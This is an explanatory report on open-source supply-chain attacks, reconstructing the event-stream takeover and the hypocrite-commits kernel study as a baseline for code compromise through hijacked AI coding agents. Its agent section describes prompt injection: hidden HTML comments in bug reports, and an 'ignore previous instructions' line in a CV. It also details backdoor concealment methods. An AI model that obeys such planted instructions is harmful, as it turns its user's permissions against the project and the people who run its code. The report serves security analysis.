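# Malicious commits in open-source history as a baseline for code compromise through hijacked AI agents

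## How does a change get into an open-source project, and what can stop it?

Anyone may read, copy and alter the source code of open-source software. Much of this software comes from small projects whose maintainers (the people who can accept changes and, usually, publish new versions) take contributions from people they have never met. Companies and other projects build on this software, so an attacker who gets a harmful change into one widely used project can reach everyone who runs it, including people who have never heard of it.

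Four episodes are documented well enough to reconstruct in detail: the takeover of the JavaScript package event-stream in 2018, a university study that sent deliberately flawed patches to the Linux kernel in 2020, the forged commits in the repository of the PHP programming language in 2021, and the backdoor operation against the compression software xz Utils, which ran from 2021 to 2024. People did the work in all four. Many projects have since begun using AI systems that write and commit code, and an outsider who can plant instructions where such a system will read them may be able to skip part of that work. Which part depends on how a change ordinarily gets into a project.

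### From a stranger's computer to a user's machine

Suppose a programmer with no connection to a small JavaScript date library finds that it crashes on 29 February. She copies the library's code to her computer, corrects two lines, and records the change in git, the program most open-source projects use to keep their history. The recorded change is called a commit, and it is stored with a message and an author's name. The shared copy of the project's code and history is called its repository, and this one is hosted on GitHub.

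The author name on a commit is free text. Git takes it from a setting on the contributor's computer, and according to git's manual page, *git-commit(1)*, the name can have any form and has "no effect on authentication". Falco's *Git has a feature to "sign" commits, but what is signing* gives an example. Jen enters Seth's email address in her settings, makes a commit and uploads it with her own GitHub login, and GitHub displays the commit under Seth's name with a link to his profile. The login controls who may upload but doesn't verify the author name. A cryptographic signature can tie the two together. According to GitHub's *Using a verified email address in your GPG key*, the site checks a signed commit by comparing the committer's email address with the addresses on the signing key and on the account. Git doesn't require signatures unless someone configures it to.

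To get her fix into the library, the programmer opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to the project. Someone with write access, which is permission to add commits directly to the repository, must accept, or merge, the change before it becomes part of the project. The programmer doesn't have write access, but she doesn't need it to propose a change. According to the permissions table in GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations*, the lowest role is enough to report a bug, copy the repository and send a pull request from the copy, while merging requires the write role.

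The Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, uses emailed patches instead. A contributor posts the change to a mailing list, other developers comment, and the maintainer of the relevant subsystem (networking, say, or memory management) decides whether to accept it. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *How the development process works*, only Linus Torvalds can merge changes into the main repository, but he can't inspect them all. Of the more than 9,500 patches in version 2.6.38, he chose 112 himself. For the rest he mostly relied on the subsystem maintainers, who in turn rely on maintainers below them, an arrangement the kernel developers call a chain of trust.

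On GitHub, the pull request triggers continuous integration (CI), automated jobs that build and test each change. Microsoft's *What are pull requests?* gives unit tests, formatting checks and security scans as typical examples, and a project can block the merge until they pass. These jobs are good at catching a fix that breaks something else but poor at catching a backdoor, a hidden function that gives access to anyone who knows the secret trigger, because the program still works normally for everybody else. *Not In My Git Yard* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and Zacchiroli, 2026) describes a compromised version of the file server vsFTPd that gave full control of the machine to anyone who logged in with ":)" as the username. An ordinary test suite is unlikely to include that username. Some projects also run fuzzing, which feeds a program large numbers of generated inputs, but usually for about ten minutes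 per change and to look for crashes.

Better automated checks are possible. Lily, a tool built by Kokkonis and colleagues, checks for behaviour that is both new and unusual for the program. It detected backdoored commits 90% of the time on average and raised false alarms on 0.2% of safe ones. The test included only 13 backdoored commits, so the detection rate is a rough estimate.

Next, a person reads the change. On GitHub, one page shows the description, the discussion, the test results and a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code (*About pull requests*). Review may take a minute for a two-line fix with a clear bug report behind it. A maintainer then merges the stranger's code into the project.

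How much of this is compulsory depends on the project. Microsoft's *How does GitHub organization and permissions work?* lists protection rules that a project can switch on to require pull requests for every change, passing tests, and signed commits. Without such rules, anyone with write access can commit straight to the main branch without review. Libraries with a single maintainer often work this way because there is no one else to review changes.

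### From the repository to the release

The fix still hasn't reached any users. Most of them install a release artefact, the packaged file that the project publishes for download, rather than code from the repository. JavaScript projects usually publish on npm, a public registry of packages. Publishing rights there are separate from write access on GitHub, so a person can have either without the other. npm keeps a list of owners for each package, and any owner can publish new versions and add more owners. The list has only one level of access, so a helper who needs to publish one urgent fix gets the same powers as the founder.

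Automation can recombine permission to change a project's code with permission to publish its package. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) describes how a project can authorise a particular CI workflow to publish its package, so maintainers don't need to keep a long-lived npm credential. But GitHub's write role includes the right to edit and run workflows, so depending on the project's other settings, someone with write access may be able to trigger a release without being listed as an owner on npm. GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026) describes a newer option, a staging queue in which a new version can't be installed until a maintainer approves it and passes a two-factor login check.

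The package that users install does not have to match the code in the repository. On npm and on PyPI, the registry for Python, maintainers build the package themselves, on a laptop or in a CI job, and upload it. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the registry has no authoritative record of how the package was produced. (The Linux distribution Debian instead builds packages from signed source on its own machines.) An attacker who controls the build or the upload can give users code that no reviewer ever saw.

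Solarin and colleagues measured how well an outsider could check that a published package matches its source. They took 34,005 packages from four registries and tried to find the source behind each published file, rebuild it and compare the two, ignoring differences that could not affect what the code does. Among packages without a signed record of their origin, between 52.9% (npm) and 87.4% (Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language) of the completed rebuilds matched. On npm only 50.9% of rebuilds ran to completion, so an outsider could confirm roughly 27% of those packages. Routine causes, namely changed versions of build tools, files that the build generates, and automatic edits during the build, accounted for 61% of the causes of mismatches they traced. That is reassuring about most packages, but it also means a mismatch is too common to raise suspicion by itself. One kind of mismatch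 is a "phantom file", which *SoK* (2025) defines as a file in the package with no identical counterpart in the repository.

The last step requires no decision by the user. A calendar application lists the date library as a dependency, which is outside code that a program pulls in and runs as its own. When someone next installs the calendar, the package manager may also fetch the newest acceptable version of the library. The user gets the leap-year fix, or whatever else is in the file, without knowing that the library exists.

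### Six barriers

An attacker who wants to use this route has to get past some or all of six barriers.

- *Access* is the permission that the chosen way in requires, such as write access, publishing rights or control of a server. Sending a pull request requires almost none.
- *Trust* is the willingness of maintainers to hand someone permissions, or to look less closely at a change because of who seems to have sent it.
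- *Disguise* is the work of making harmful code pass for something ordinary: a bug fix, a test file, a routine update.
- *Review* covers the checks between a proposed change and its merge, both the automated jobs and the human reader.
- *Release* is the step from the repository into the artefact that people install. A harmful commit that never ships harms few users.
- *Later detection* is the chance that someone notices after the code is out. The attacker has to stay hidden for long enough to get some use from it.

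Few attacks face all six barriers in full. Someone who steals an npm owner's credentials and uploads a malicious package bypasses review and doesn't need anyone's trust, whereas someone who sends a pull request starts with no access and has to get through review. The effort required varies as much as the route. One barrier may take an attacker an afternoon of programming and another a year of patient correspondence. Some barriers also add risk, because each message and commit leaves a trace that investigators can follow later.

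### Coding agents, and how an attacker hijacks one

A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project's files and discussions and can edit code, run commands and propose or make commits. It is built around a large language model, which produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Other software turns some of that text into actions, such as opening a file or running the tests. An agent given the report about 29 February could find the faulty lines, correct them and open the pull request while the maintainer did something else.

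Well-known coding agents include Codex, Devin, Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a study of more than 120,000 repositories, which estimated that 22% to 29% had adopted coding agents by February 2026. The share looks higher among new projects. In the sample used in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects* (2026), agents were already ubiquitous, and a large proportion of the projects were written almost entirely by agents.

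Projects use AI agents for more than writing code. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes agents that sort incoming bug reports, review pull requests, or run inside CI. Many hold a token, a digital key to the repository, and some have a command line or access to the project's secrets. An agent assigned to label bug reports can still change the code if its token grants write access.

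All of these agents read text by strangers, who can plant instructions in it for the agent to follow, an attack called prompt injection. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's tool that scores CVs. One candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the tool to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the tool does so. Databases once had a similar weakness, which programmers fixed by marking user input as data that the database must never execute. Language models have no such marking. A model receives the maintainer's instructions and the stranger's text as one stream and predicts the next piece of text from all of it. David C therefore doubts that anyone will ever eliminate prompt injection completely, and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy",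 meaning that an outsider with less authority than the model can persuade it to use its authority.

On GitHub, an attacker can put text in front of a project's own agents by filing a bug report, which anyone with an account can do. The report can include a comment in HTML, the markup language of web pages. GitHub doesn't display the comment on the page, but an agent reading the raw text receives it in full. A maintainer of the date library would see only a complaint about leap years, while the agent would also see an instruction to add one more line to the fix. Nakibly and Babo found real attempts to steer other people's agents through hidden text, though only in about one of every 3.3 million items they searched.

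A hijacked agent is a coding agent that works for a legitimate user but is following an attacker's injected instructions. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes a test in which an agent comes across planted instructions while doing a legitimate task for its user. The hijack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task. An agent that reads the hidden comment and carries on with the leap-year fix is not hijacked, and neither is one that introduces a security hole through its own mistake. A hijacked agent is useful to an attacker because it keeps the permissions its user gave it.

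An agent run by an outside attacker might open accounts, send pull requests and answer reviewers' questions around the clock, but it starts with the same permissions as any other outsider and has to earn more. It saves the attacker labour, whereas a hijacked agent gives the attacker a position inside the project. One attack could involve both, if the attacker's agent wrote the bug report that hijacked the project's own agent.

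The older cases provide a rough baseline for judging how much that position would help an attacker. None of those attackers had a project's own coding agent to hijack, so the record shows how much time, skill and risk of exposure each barrier involved without one. One can then ask whether a hijacked agent would remove each of these requirements. The baseline includes one academic experiment, whose researchers had no need to stay hidden or to profit from the flaws. It also includes only attempts that came to light. Kokkonis and colleagues attribute the discovery of past backdoors to manual inspection and chance, so there may well be others that nobody has found, and those could have required less time, skill or risk.

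## How did a stranger take over event-stream in 2018?

The attacker got write access and publishing rights to event-stream by asking for them in an email. Event-stream, which Dominic Tarr wrote in 2011, is a JavaScript package for processing data piece by piece as it arrives. By late 2018 it had roughly two million downloads a week, according to *Malicious code found in npm package event-stream downloaded 8 million times* (2018), a report by the security company Snyk. Snyk's later report, *A post-mortem of the malicious event-stream backdoor* (2018), counted 3,931 other packages that used it. *A Systematic Analysis of the Event-Stream Incident* (Arvanitis, Ntousakis et al., 2022) put the number at more than 1,500. The higher count probably includes packages that used event-stream only through another package.

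### The handover

Tarr had stopped using event-stream years earlier. He said in a podcast interview, Changelog's *The insider perspective on the event-stream compromise*, that he had twice replaced it with newer designs of his own. It became popular only after that, when the build tool Gulp used it in its documentation. Tarr had 422 packages on npm by then, and he described his maintenance of event-stream as "basically ignoring it". Its latest version, 3.3.4, was two years old.

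Around the start of September 2018, someone with the account name right9ctrl emailed Tarr to say that the package had been useful and to offer a few hours a week to maintain it. Nobody had offered before, and Tarr accepted at once. He tried to transfer the GitHub repository to right9ctrl, but the transfer failed because right9ctrl already had a copy of it, according to *STAMPing on event-stream*, an analysis of the incident. Tarr instead made right9ctrl an administrator of the existing repository and added the account as a publisher on npm. Right9ctrl could now change and release the package, while the project stayed under Tarr's name.

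Accounts differ on whether right9ctrl did any useful work before the handover. According to *The event-stream vulnerability*, an entry in the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's catalogue of attacks, right9ctrl won Tarr's trust through meaningful contributions, which led to the handover. But the commits listed by Snyk and by Arvanitis and colleagues all came after the handover, and Tarr remembers only the email. On that evidence, the attacker gained Tarr's trust with one friendly message, whereas the xz attacker later spent years gaining a maintainer's trust.

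A few weeks after the handover, Tarr decided to get rid of about 340 packages that he no longer wanted to answer questions about. He moved hundreds of them to a new npm account and deliberately forgot the password. If a package already had another active publisher, he just removed himself. He did this with event-stream because right9ctrl's useful commits made it seem that right9ctrl was maintaining it. After that, Tarr could not publish or withdraw versions of event-stream.

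### A dependency that turned harmful later

The preparation began before the email, on 5 August, when an npm user under the name Antonio Macias published flatmap-stream, a small, harmless package that added a function called flatmap to streams. It was a plausible addition to event-stream, because a user had asked in 2015 whether such a function would be welcome and Tarr had replied that he would accept a contribution. Snyk suggests that the attacker found this exchange and planned around it, though nobody has confirmed that.

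On 4 and 5 September right9ctrl updated a dependency, added usage examples and released event-stream 3.3.5. None of this was harmful. The next release, 3.3.6, added flatmap-stream as a dependency. CNCF dates that release to 4 September, but npm's *Details about the event-stream incident* (2018), the registry's own account, gives 9 September, which matches the dated commits in Snyk's timeline.

Version 3.3.6 of event-stream was harmless when it came out, because the only available version of flatmap-stream, 0.1.0, was clean. But right9ctrl had listed the dependency as "^0.1.0", and the caret allowed npm to install later compatible versions, including a future 0.1.1. Projects often write their dependencies this way to get bug fixes automatically.

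A week later, on 16 September, right9ctrl removed flatmap-stream and released event-stream 4.0.0, so the dependency no longer appeared in the newest source code. Many users stayed on 3.3.6, because a change in the first number of a version signals that an update may break existing programs, and package managers don't normally install such updates automatically. STAMPing on event-stream points out that people who used event-stream directly might notice 4.0.0 and move to it, while those who received it through another package probably wouldn't, and were also the least likely to inspect it.

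On 5 October, flatmap-stream 0.1.1 appeared on npm with the harmful code. Every fresh installation of event-stream 3.3.6 could now fetch that version, although nobody had changed event-stream for two weeks. A reviewer who had read 3.3.6 and all its dependencies on 9 September would have found nothing wrong.

The target was Copay, a bitcoin wallet from the payments company BitPay. Copay used event-stream indirectly. It depended on a package called npm-run-all, which used ps-tree, which used event-stream, which used flatmap-stream. *STAMPing on event-stream* estimates that Copay had about 2,700 dependencies in all.

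### Code that ran only inside Copay

JavaScript packages often include a second, "minified" copy of their code, which a tool produces by stripping out comments and spaces and shortening names. Minified code helps web pages load faster but is hard for people to read. On GitHub, both the ordinary and the minified file of flatmap-stream looked innocent. In the package on npm, the minified file had extra code, as CNCF describes, and there was also a file of supposed test data. Neither was on GitHub, so reading the repository could not have exposed the attack.

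The supposed test data held two encrypted programs. Whenever something loaded flatmap-stream, the extra code read the description of the project it was running in, which npm makes available to scripts, and tried it as the decryption key. The right key was Copay's description, "A Secure Bitcoin Wallet". With any other description, the decryption failed, and the code suppressed the error and stopped. Investigators couldn't read the hidden programs at first either, because they didn't have the key. A GitHub user, maths22, found the key by trying the descriptions of npm packages until Copay's worked.

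Arvanitis and colleagues analyzed the decrypted code. On a Copay developer's computer, it first checked whether the build was a phone or desktop release rather than an internal test version. If so, it added the final piece of code to a file in a barcode-reading library that Copay also used, then reset the file's timestamps to make it look unchanged. When the build finished and the altered copy was in the wallet app, it restored the original file.

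On a customer's device, that final piece looked for accounts holding more than 100 bitcoin or 1,000 bitcoin cash, a separate currency that split off from bitcoin in 2017. A hundred bitcoin was worth roughly $400,000 to $600,000 that autumn. According to npm, the code sent those customers' account data and private keys, the secrets that let their holder spend the money, to an outside server. Arvanitis and colleagues say instead that it sent account credentials regardless of balance and applied the threshold only to the private keys. To get the keys, the code replaced the wallet's function for retrieving them with one that returned the same result and also passed a copy to the attacker.

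This was far more work than writing to Tarr. The attacker had to know Copay's build scripts and the libraries it used, and write code that did nothing noticeable outside Copay. Arvanitis and colleagues think common analysis tools would probably have missed this code. Tools that read source code usually run on the repository, which didn't contain the harmful code, and the encrypted parts would have been hard for them to analyze anyway. Tools that watch a program run would have needed to run the code inside a production copy of Copay connected to the live bitcoin network.

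Copay's developers initially told npm that no infected version had reached the public, but BitPay later confirmed that Copay versions 5.0.2 through 5.1.0 contained the malicious code and that 5.2.0 removed it. The company's other wallet, the BitPay app, also contained the code but was not vulnerable. *CVE-2018-1000851 Detail* (2018), the record in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, starts the affected range at 5.0.1, but BitPay built the software and its figure matches npm's.

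It is uncertain whether the attacker stole any money. In its first notice, which Cyware quoted, BitPay said the question was still under investigation. Tarr told Changelog that the attack failed completely, while Arvanitis and colleagues write that it directly affected several users. Neither offers evidence either way. *Security Issues in Language-based Software Ecosystems* (2019) calls the amount stolen unclear. BitPay advised customers to assume the attacker might have their keys and to move their funds to new wallets.

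### How a warning message exposed it

On 29 October a developer named Jayden Seric reported an unexpected warning from nodemon, a tool that restarts a program when its code changes. The warning concerned createDecipher, an outdated function for decrypting data. Nodemon relied on event-stream and so loaded flatmap-stream, which contained the hidden code. That code had to attempt the decryption to check whether it was inside Copay, so it called createDecipher on every machine where it ran. Each call made recent versions of Node.js, the software that runs JavaScript outside a browser, print a warning, so the encryption that concealed what the code did also gave people a reason to inspect it.

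Nobody worked out the cause for another three weeks. On 20 November Ayrton Sparling, known on GitHub as FallingSnow, opened a public issue in the event-stream repository, reporting a suspected attack and asking why right9ctrl had access. The story spread widely on 26 November. That day npm removed flatmap-stream and event-stream 3.3.6 and took over ownership of event-stream. In its first advisory, quoted in eWeek's *Node.js Event-Stream Hack Exposes Supply Chain Security Risks*, npm admitted that it did not yet know what the encrypted part did and told anyone who found the package to treat their system as compromised.

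npm's account puts its first notice of the problem on the morning of 26 November. According to *STAMPing on event-stream*, people had written to npm by 22 November at the latest. The analysis attributes part of the delay to the Thanksgiving holiday and also found contradictory instructions for reporting a malicious package. Tarr thinks he would have withdrawn the version himself as soon as he saw the issue, had he not given up his own access a few weeks before.

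The harmful code had been available for 46 days when Sparling opened the issue and for 52 when npm removed it. Snyk's early report gives two and a half months and nearly eight million downloads, but it counts from September, when flatmap-stream was still clean, so the harmful version must have had fewer downloads. It is also unclear when Copay first shipped the code. *STAMPing on event-stream* dates the relevant Copay release to 1 October, but flatmap-stream 0.1.1 didn't exist until four days later, so the first infected release must have been later.

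Luck played a large part in the discovery. Snyk thinks the package would probably have stayed hidden for a long time without the warning. Tarr wondered whether the attacker had hidden the code too elaborately, and whether unencrypted code in the public repository might have attracted less attention.

### Was it Tarr's fault?

Many people blamed Tarr for giving a package that thousands of projects used to someone he knew nothing about. He could easily have done nothing instead. He told Changelog that event-stream still worked and needed no improvements, so leaving 3.3.4 in place would have caused its users few problems. In the same interview, the hosts passed on a listener's suggestion that a maintainer who wants to stop should announce it and let others continue the code under a new name. For example, after CanCan's author stopped working on the Ruby library, other programmers continued it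 as CanCanCan, which earned its own reputation before users switched.

Tarr objected that an attacker could also offer the replacement, answer questions helpfully and wait for people to adopt it. He was right, but each project would then have to choose the new package. The stranger who took over event-stream could send updates, without asking, to users who had chosen the package when Tarr maintained it.

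Tarr defended himself on 26 November in a *statement on event-stream compromise* (dominictarr, 2018). He said he had written the package for fun and to learn, and that once the fun is gone, "you get literally nothing from maintaining a popular package". He compared it to a restaurant job where his employer promoted him from dishwasher to cook, for 50 cents more an hour and far more responsibility. He added that sharing publishing rights with contributors had been common practice since the early days of npm, and that right9ctrl had seemed to be trying to help. Snyk also describes such transfers as fairly common, and as a way to keep projects going when their authors can't or won't continue.

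He proposed that either companies pay maintainers or people who depend on a package help maintain it. He preferred the second option because the people making decisions would then be the ones who suffered from bad ones. npm's tools still treated him as responsible for code that no longer interested him. He could have marked the package as deprecated, but that felt wrong to him for code that still worked. He was already leaning towards abandoning his old packages in bulk, and thought he might have turned right9ctrl down if the email had arrived a month later.

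*STAMPing on event-stream* argues more broadly against blaming him. It uses safety researcher Nancy Leveson's method of examining why a whole system allowed an accident instead of looking for one culprit. Very roughly 1,700 people managed the packages that Copay relied on. If Copay's safety depends on all of them judging strangers correctly, it will eventually fail, however careful most of them are. npm had no check on new maintainers and did not alert users when a package changed hands. *What are Weak Links in the npm Supply Chain?* (2021) likewise treats event-stream as an attack on an overloaded maintainer, since someone who owns many packages may not have time to secure them all.

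Tarr was fairly criticised for handing over a package that other people trusted without checking who was receiving it. But more caution on his part would have protected only his own packages, and the attacker could have written to another maintainer on whom Copay depended. BitPay responded by locking Copay's dependencies to fixed versions between major releases, apart from security patches, and by restricting the internet addresses that the app could contact. Neither measure relied on maintainers using better judgement.

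## What did the hypocrite-commits study show about code review?

The event-stream attacker never had to get past a reviewer. In August 2020, Wu and Lu, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, tried to do so as outsiders by sending deliberately harmful patches to the Linux kernel. Their paper, *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, defines a hypocrite commit as a patch that fixes a minor problem and, in doing so, creates a serious one.

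Wu and Lu studied records of honest mistakes, which suggest that the kernel's expert reviewers often miss flaws of this kind. They also tested maintainers without their knowledge and presented the trial as proof that deliberate flaws get through too. But the maintainers rejected every patch in the trial that was actually flawed.

### A vulnerability with one piece missing

The trial used a type of bug called a use-after-free, in which kernel code keeps using a piece of memory after it has been freed for reuse. An attacker who manages to fill that memory with new data before the code reads it may be able to take control of the code.

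Wu and Lu split a use-after-free bug into three conditions: something frees the memory, something uses it, and the use comes after the free. They call code that meets only some of the conditions an "immature vulnerability". It does no harm yet, so bug-finding tools don't report it. Kernel maintainers also tend to refuse patches that guard against problems that don't exist yet, partly because they already have too many patches to read. An attacker can therefore look for an immature vulnerability with a small, real bug nearby, and fix that bug with a patch that also supplies the missing condition.

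Wu and Lu only considered patches of under 30 lines that add no new features, because they assumed a stranger could not get a large change accepted. This restriction is mild, since earlier research had found that more than 70% of bug fixes are that short.

The study's main example is CVE-2019-12819, a vulnerability introduced by accident. (A CVE number identifies an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.) The vulnerability depends on reference counting, which the kernel uses to decide when it can free an object. The count goes up when code starts using the object and down when that code has finished. When the count reaches zero, the kernel automatically frees the object.

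The faulty patch changed a function that registers a bus, a connection between pieces of hardware. If registration failed, the function printed an error message and returned without lowering the bus's reference count. The patch added one line, `put_device(&bus->dev)`, to lower it. Kernel programmers often do this when something fails, because otherwise the count might never reach zero and the memory would never be freed. But here the new line brought the count to zero, so the kernel freed the bus. `mdiobus_free()`, which also runs when registration fails, then used the bus and freed it again.

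The added line looked like good practice. To see the problem, a reviewer had to know that lowering the count would free the bus and that other code would clean up after the same failure. Tests were unlikely to catch the bug because they rarely make registration fail. It stayed in the kernel for five years.

### How often reviewers caught honest mistakes

To see how often minor patches introduce vulnerabilities, Wu and Lu collected kernel vulnerabilities with CVE numbers for which they could find both the patch that introduced the flaw and the patch that fixed it. Minor patches had introduced 138 of them, or 9.8%. Wu and Lu blamed most of the missed flaws on complicated code, but thought that about 9% were quite obvious and had been missed through carelessness.

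The researchers also wrote programs to search the kernel for places where a small patch could complete a use-after-free. The programs found 921 places where a patch might free memory too early and 4,657 where an error message might use memory too late. In a separate count, the researchers found 1,085 objects that two functions could use and free at the same time. The total, 6,663, is probably the source of the paper's figure of "more than 6K" immature vulnerabilities. These are only candidates, because the programs could not determine whether a patch in a given place would look natural or whether anyone could exploit the result.

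The paper's best-known figure is that maintainers catch only about 19% of use-after-free bugs in patches that involve concurrency (code that runs at the same time as other code). Wu and Lu counted the use-after-free bugs from January 2015 to August 2020 that maintainers had blocked during review, and those that had got into the kernel and were found later. The catch rate is the number blocked divided by the total of both groups.

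| What the flawed patch involved | Share caught in review |
|---|---|
| Concurrency | 19.4% |
| Implicit release (a function frees memory although its name doesn't suggest it) | 36.3% |
| Aliases (two names for the same memory) | 38.4% |
| Error paths (code that runs only when something fails) | 42.0% |
| Indirect calls (the program picks which function to call as it runs) | 5 of 9 |
| Baseline for comparison | 56.6% |

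One example in the study shows why concurrency is hard to review. A driver for a USB device had one function that ran when somebody unplugged the device and another that ran when a program stopped using it. Both could run at once, so they used a lock to take turns. A patch moved the line that marks the device as absent to just before the unplugging function took the lock. The other function could then find the device marked absent and free its memory while the unplugging function was still using it. The moved line is ordinary, and a reviewer would have to imagine the two functions interleaving in one particular order to see the danger.

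Wu and Lu describe their catch rates as upper bounds, because some bugs that got past review must still be undiscovered, and counting them would lower the rates. That holds only if they found all the bugs that reviewers blocked. A maintainer who rejects a patch for being badly written may stop a use-after-free without mentioning it, and a search for blocked bugs could easily miss that bug. The true rates could therefore be higher or lower. Except for indirect calls, the paper gives percentages without the counts behind them, so their precision is also hard to judge.

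A low catch rate in review also doesn't necessarily mean that a bug will stay hidden for long. Wu and Lu measured how long bugs survived in the kernel, and those in error paths survived the second longest, after concurrency bugs. Yet reviewers caught more bugs in error paths than in patches involving aliases or implicit release. This is probably because a reviewer can read an error path like any other code, but almost nobody runs it once the code is in use. An attacker might care more about a bug surviving for years after the merge than about slightly better odds of getting it through review.

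All of these figures come from honest mistakes, and an attacker's chances could be better or worse. An attacker can choose the most confusing part of the kernel and write the patch to suit it, which should make the flaw harder to catch. But an attacker with a new email account lacks the reputation that many of the honest contributors had. Maintainers wrote 37.3% of the minor patches that introduced vulnerabilities, and another 47% came from companies. Reviewers may have looked less closely at patches from people they knew.

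### The live trial

Wu and Lu say they prepared three patches for the trial, each under five lines. One added an error message, one claimed to fix a memory leak (memory that a program never releases), and one corrected a reference count. They sent the patches from a new email account. If a maintainer replied that a patch looked good, Wu and Lu would immediately point out the hidden bug, ask the maintainer not to apply the patch, and supply a correct one. They write that in all three cases maintainers confirmed they would not apply the flawed patch, and that none of the flawed patches became a git commit. Wu and Lu (2020) repeated this account in *Clarifications on the "hypocrite commit" work (FAQ)* after people began to criticise the project.

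Kernel developers later went through the emails, which are public, one at a time. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board's *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (2021) contradicts the natural conclusion that the maintainers had approved three dangerous patches. The researchers used two false names, George Acosta and James Bond. They sent four patches for the study and a fifth that they said was a genuine fix sent under a false name by mistake.

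The only patch that a maintainer accepted was the one that added an error message to a driver for encryption hardware. A week after "Acosta" sent it, the maintainer Herbert Xu replied in the email thread *crypto* (Acosta, 2020) that he had applied it. Under the paper's procedure, the researchers should then have revealed the bug. Instead, about 18 hours later, "Acosta" asked whether the message should come before the line that disables the device, or whether the order didn't matter. Xu said he didn't think it mattered. The public thread contains no warning about a hidden bug and no request to withdraw the patch, which had become a git commit.

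Xu was right to accept the patch, which the Board found valid. The Board concluded that the researchers had failed to plant a bug because they misunderstood how the kernel manages this type of device. The patch remained in the kernel until the following spring, when Kroah-Hartman, in *Revert "crypto"* (2021), proposed removing it because the kernel does not knowingly accept anonymous contributions. So the researchers' assurance that they had put no bug into the kernel was true, but only because they were wrong to think this patch was harmful.

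The memory-leak patch, sent as "James Bond", came closest to the plan in the paper. It freed part of a table that the kernel uses to display text, although other code could still reach that part. The researchers made the patch more convincing by including a report from Syzkaller, an automated tool that many kernel developers trust. In the thread *tty/vt* (Bond, 2020), Jiri Slaby rejected the patch after seven hours because he remembered a very similar one. Maintainers had accepted that earlier patch in good faith, and Hutchings had undone it in June 2019, explaining in *Revert "consolemap"* that the supposed leak was not a leak. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, added that he had a whole talk about the episode. Because reviewers already knew about this mistake, the rejection is weak evidence of how they would treat a flaw they had never seen.

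The reference-count patch, also from "Acosta", resembled the CVE-2019-12819 mistake. It lowered the count on a device just before printing an error message that used the device. In the thread *rapidio* (Acosta, 2020), Dan Carpenter answered within five hours. He pointed out a different use-after-free in the same function and explained at some length how to reorganise the error handling. He didn't mention the planted bug, but his suggestions would have removed it from that spot anyway by moving the new line after the message.

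Carpenter may not have missed anything. In September 2021 a commenter with the same name as Carpenter's email address, error27 (2021), recalled in *Looking back at the UMN episode* that the researchers had told him he had failed to catch their use-after-free. He had replied that there wasn't one, because the calling code held its own reference and the count could not reach zero. The researchers disagreed. The small bug the patch claimed to fix was real, however. Cai (2022), in *rapidio*, fixed it more than two years later, even though Wu and Lu had written that their patches ultimately contributed to fixing three real bugs.

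A fourth patch, again from "Bond", went to the maintainer of another driver. He replied after six days, explaining why it was wrong and suggesting alternatives, even though Kroah-Hartman had remarked on the name ("Nice name...") 17 days earlier. The maintainer who received the supposedly genuine fix ignored it, according to the Board, because developers knew by then that the name was false.

The Board concluded that maintainers had caught or ignored every invalid patch and that review had "worked as intended". Its members are kernel developers who were judging their own community, but the researchers' university agreed. In its *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021), the University of Minnesota accepted that the study had consisted of four patches, one of them valid, and that none of the other three had passed review.

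The trial therefore produced three flawed patches and three refusals, far too few to estimate how often deliberate flaws get through. If reviewers normally accepted 60% of such patches, they would still refuse three in a row about 6% of the time. At the baseline catch rate of 56.6%, three straight refusals would happen about 18% of the time, so the trial doesn't contradict the historical figures. These calculations are also valid only if the patches fairly tested whether reviewers can spot a hidden bug, but Slaby had seen one of the bugs before and Carpenter disputed that another existed.

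### Consent and the ban

The researchers hadn't asked the maintainers for permission. In *Ethics concerns about paper accepted for publication*, four security specialists, including Linderud and Torres-Arias, complained in December 2020 to the conference that had accepted the paper. They argued that the study was an experiment on people, showed no sign of ethical approval, and had added to the work of developers who already had too much. Wu and Lu replied that they hadn't applied for approval beforehand because they were studying a process, not individuals. The university's ethics board later agreed that the study was not human research. Wu and Lu did apologise for wasting maintainers' time.

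The researchers explained in *An open letter to the Linux community* (2021) that they had not asked the maintainers for permission because that would have put them on the lookout. This is a real difficulty, but companies face it too when they test their staff with fake phishing emails. Readers argued over that comparison in the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021). One thought critics were treating a trivial waste of time like a medical experiment, and another replied that someone senior authorises a company's phishing tests. The researchers could have sought approval from someone senior in the kernel project without warning the reviewers.

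The dispute grew in April 2021, when the same research group sent the kernel several new patches of poor quality. Kroah-Hartman wrongly assumed that the experiment had resumed. On 20 April he asked other maintainers to reject everything from the university, and the next day he moved to reverse its earlier contributions. The new patches came from a separate bug-finding project, and within two days the Advisory Board had said that they appeared to be in good faith, according to Slashdot's *Linux Stops Reverting Most University of Minnesota Patches, Admits Good Faith*. The researchers withdrew the hypocrite-commits paper on 26 April.

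Maintainers still had reason to be suspicious. People from the university had contributed hundreds of patches over several years, some from private email addresses, and maintainers had just learned that members of the group had lied about who they were. They had no quick way to tell which old patches they could trust.

### What the second reading found

Developers therefore reviewed 435 commits again. A commenter on LWN counted 85 people who took part. The Linux Foundation Technical Advisory Board reported that 349 of the commits were correct and 39 needed fixing. Other developers had already fixed 25 more, and 12 no longer mattered because the code they changed was gone. Nine dated from before the research group existed, and one was an incorrect commit whose author had asked for its removal.

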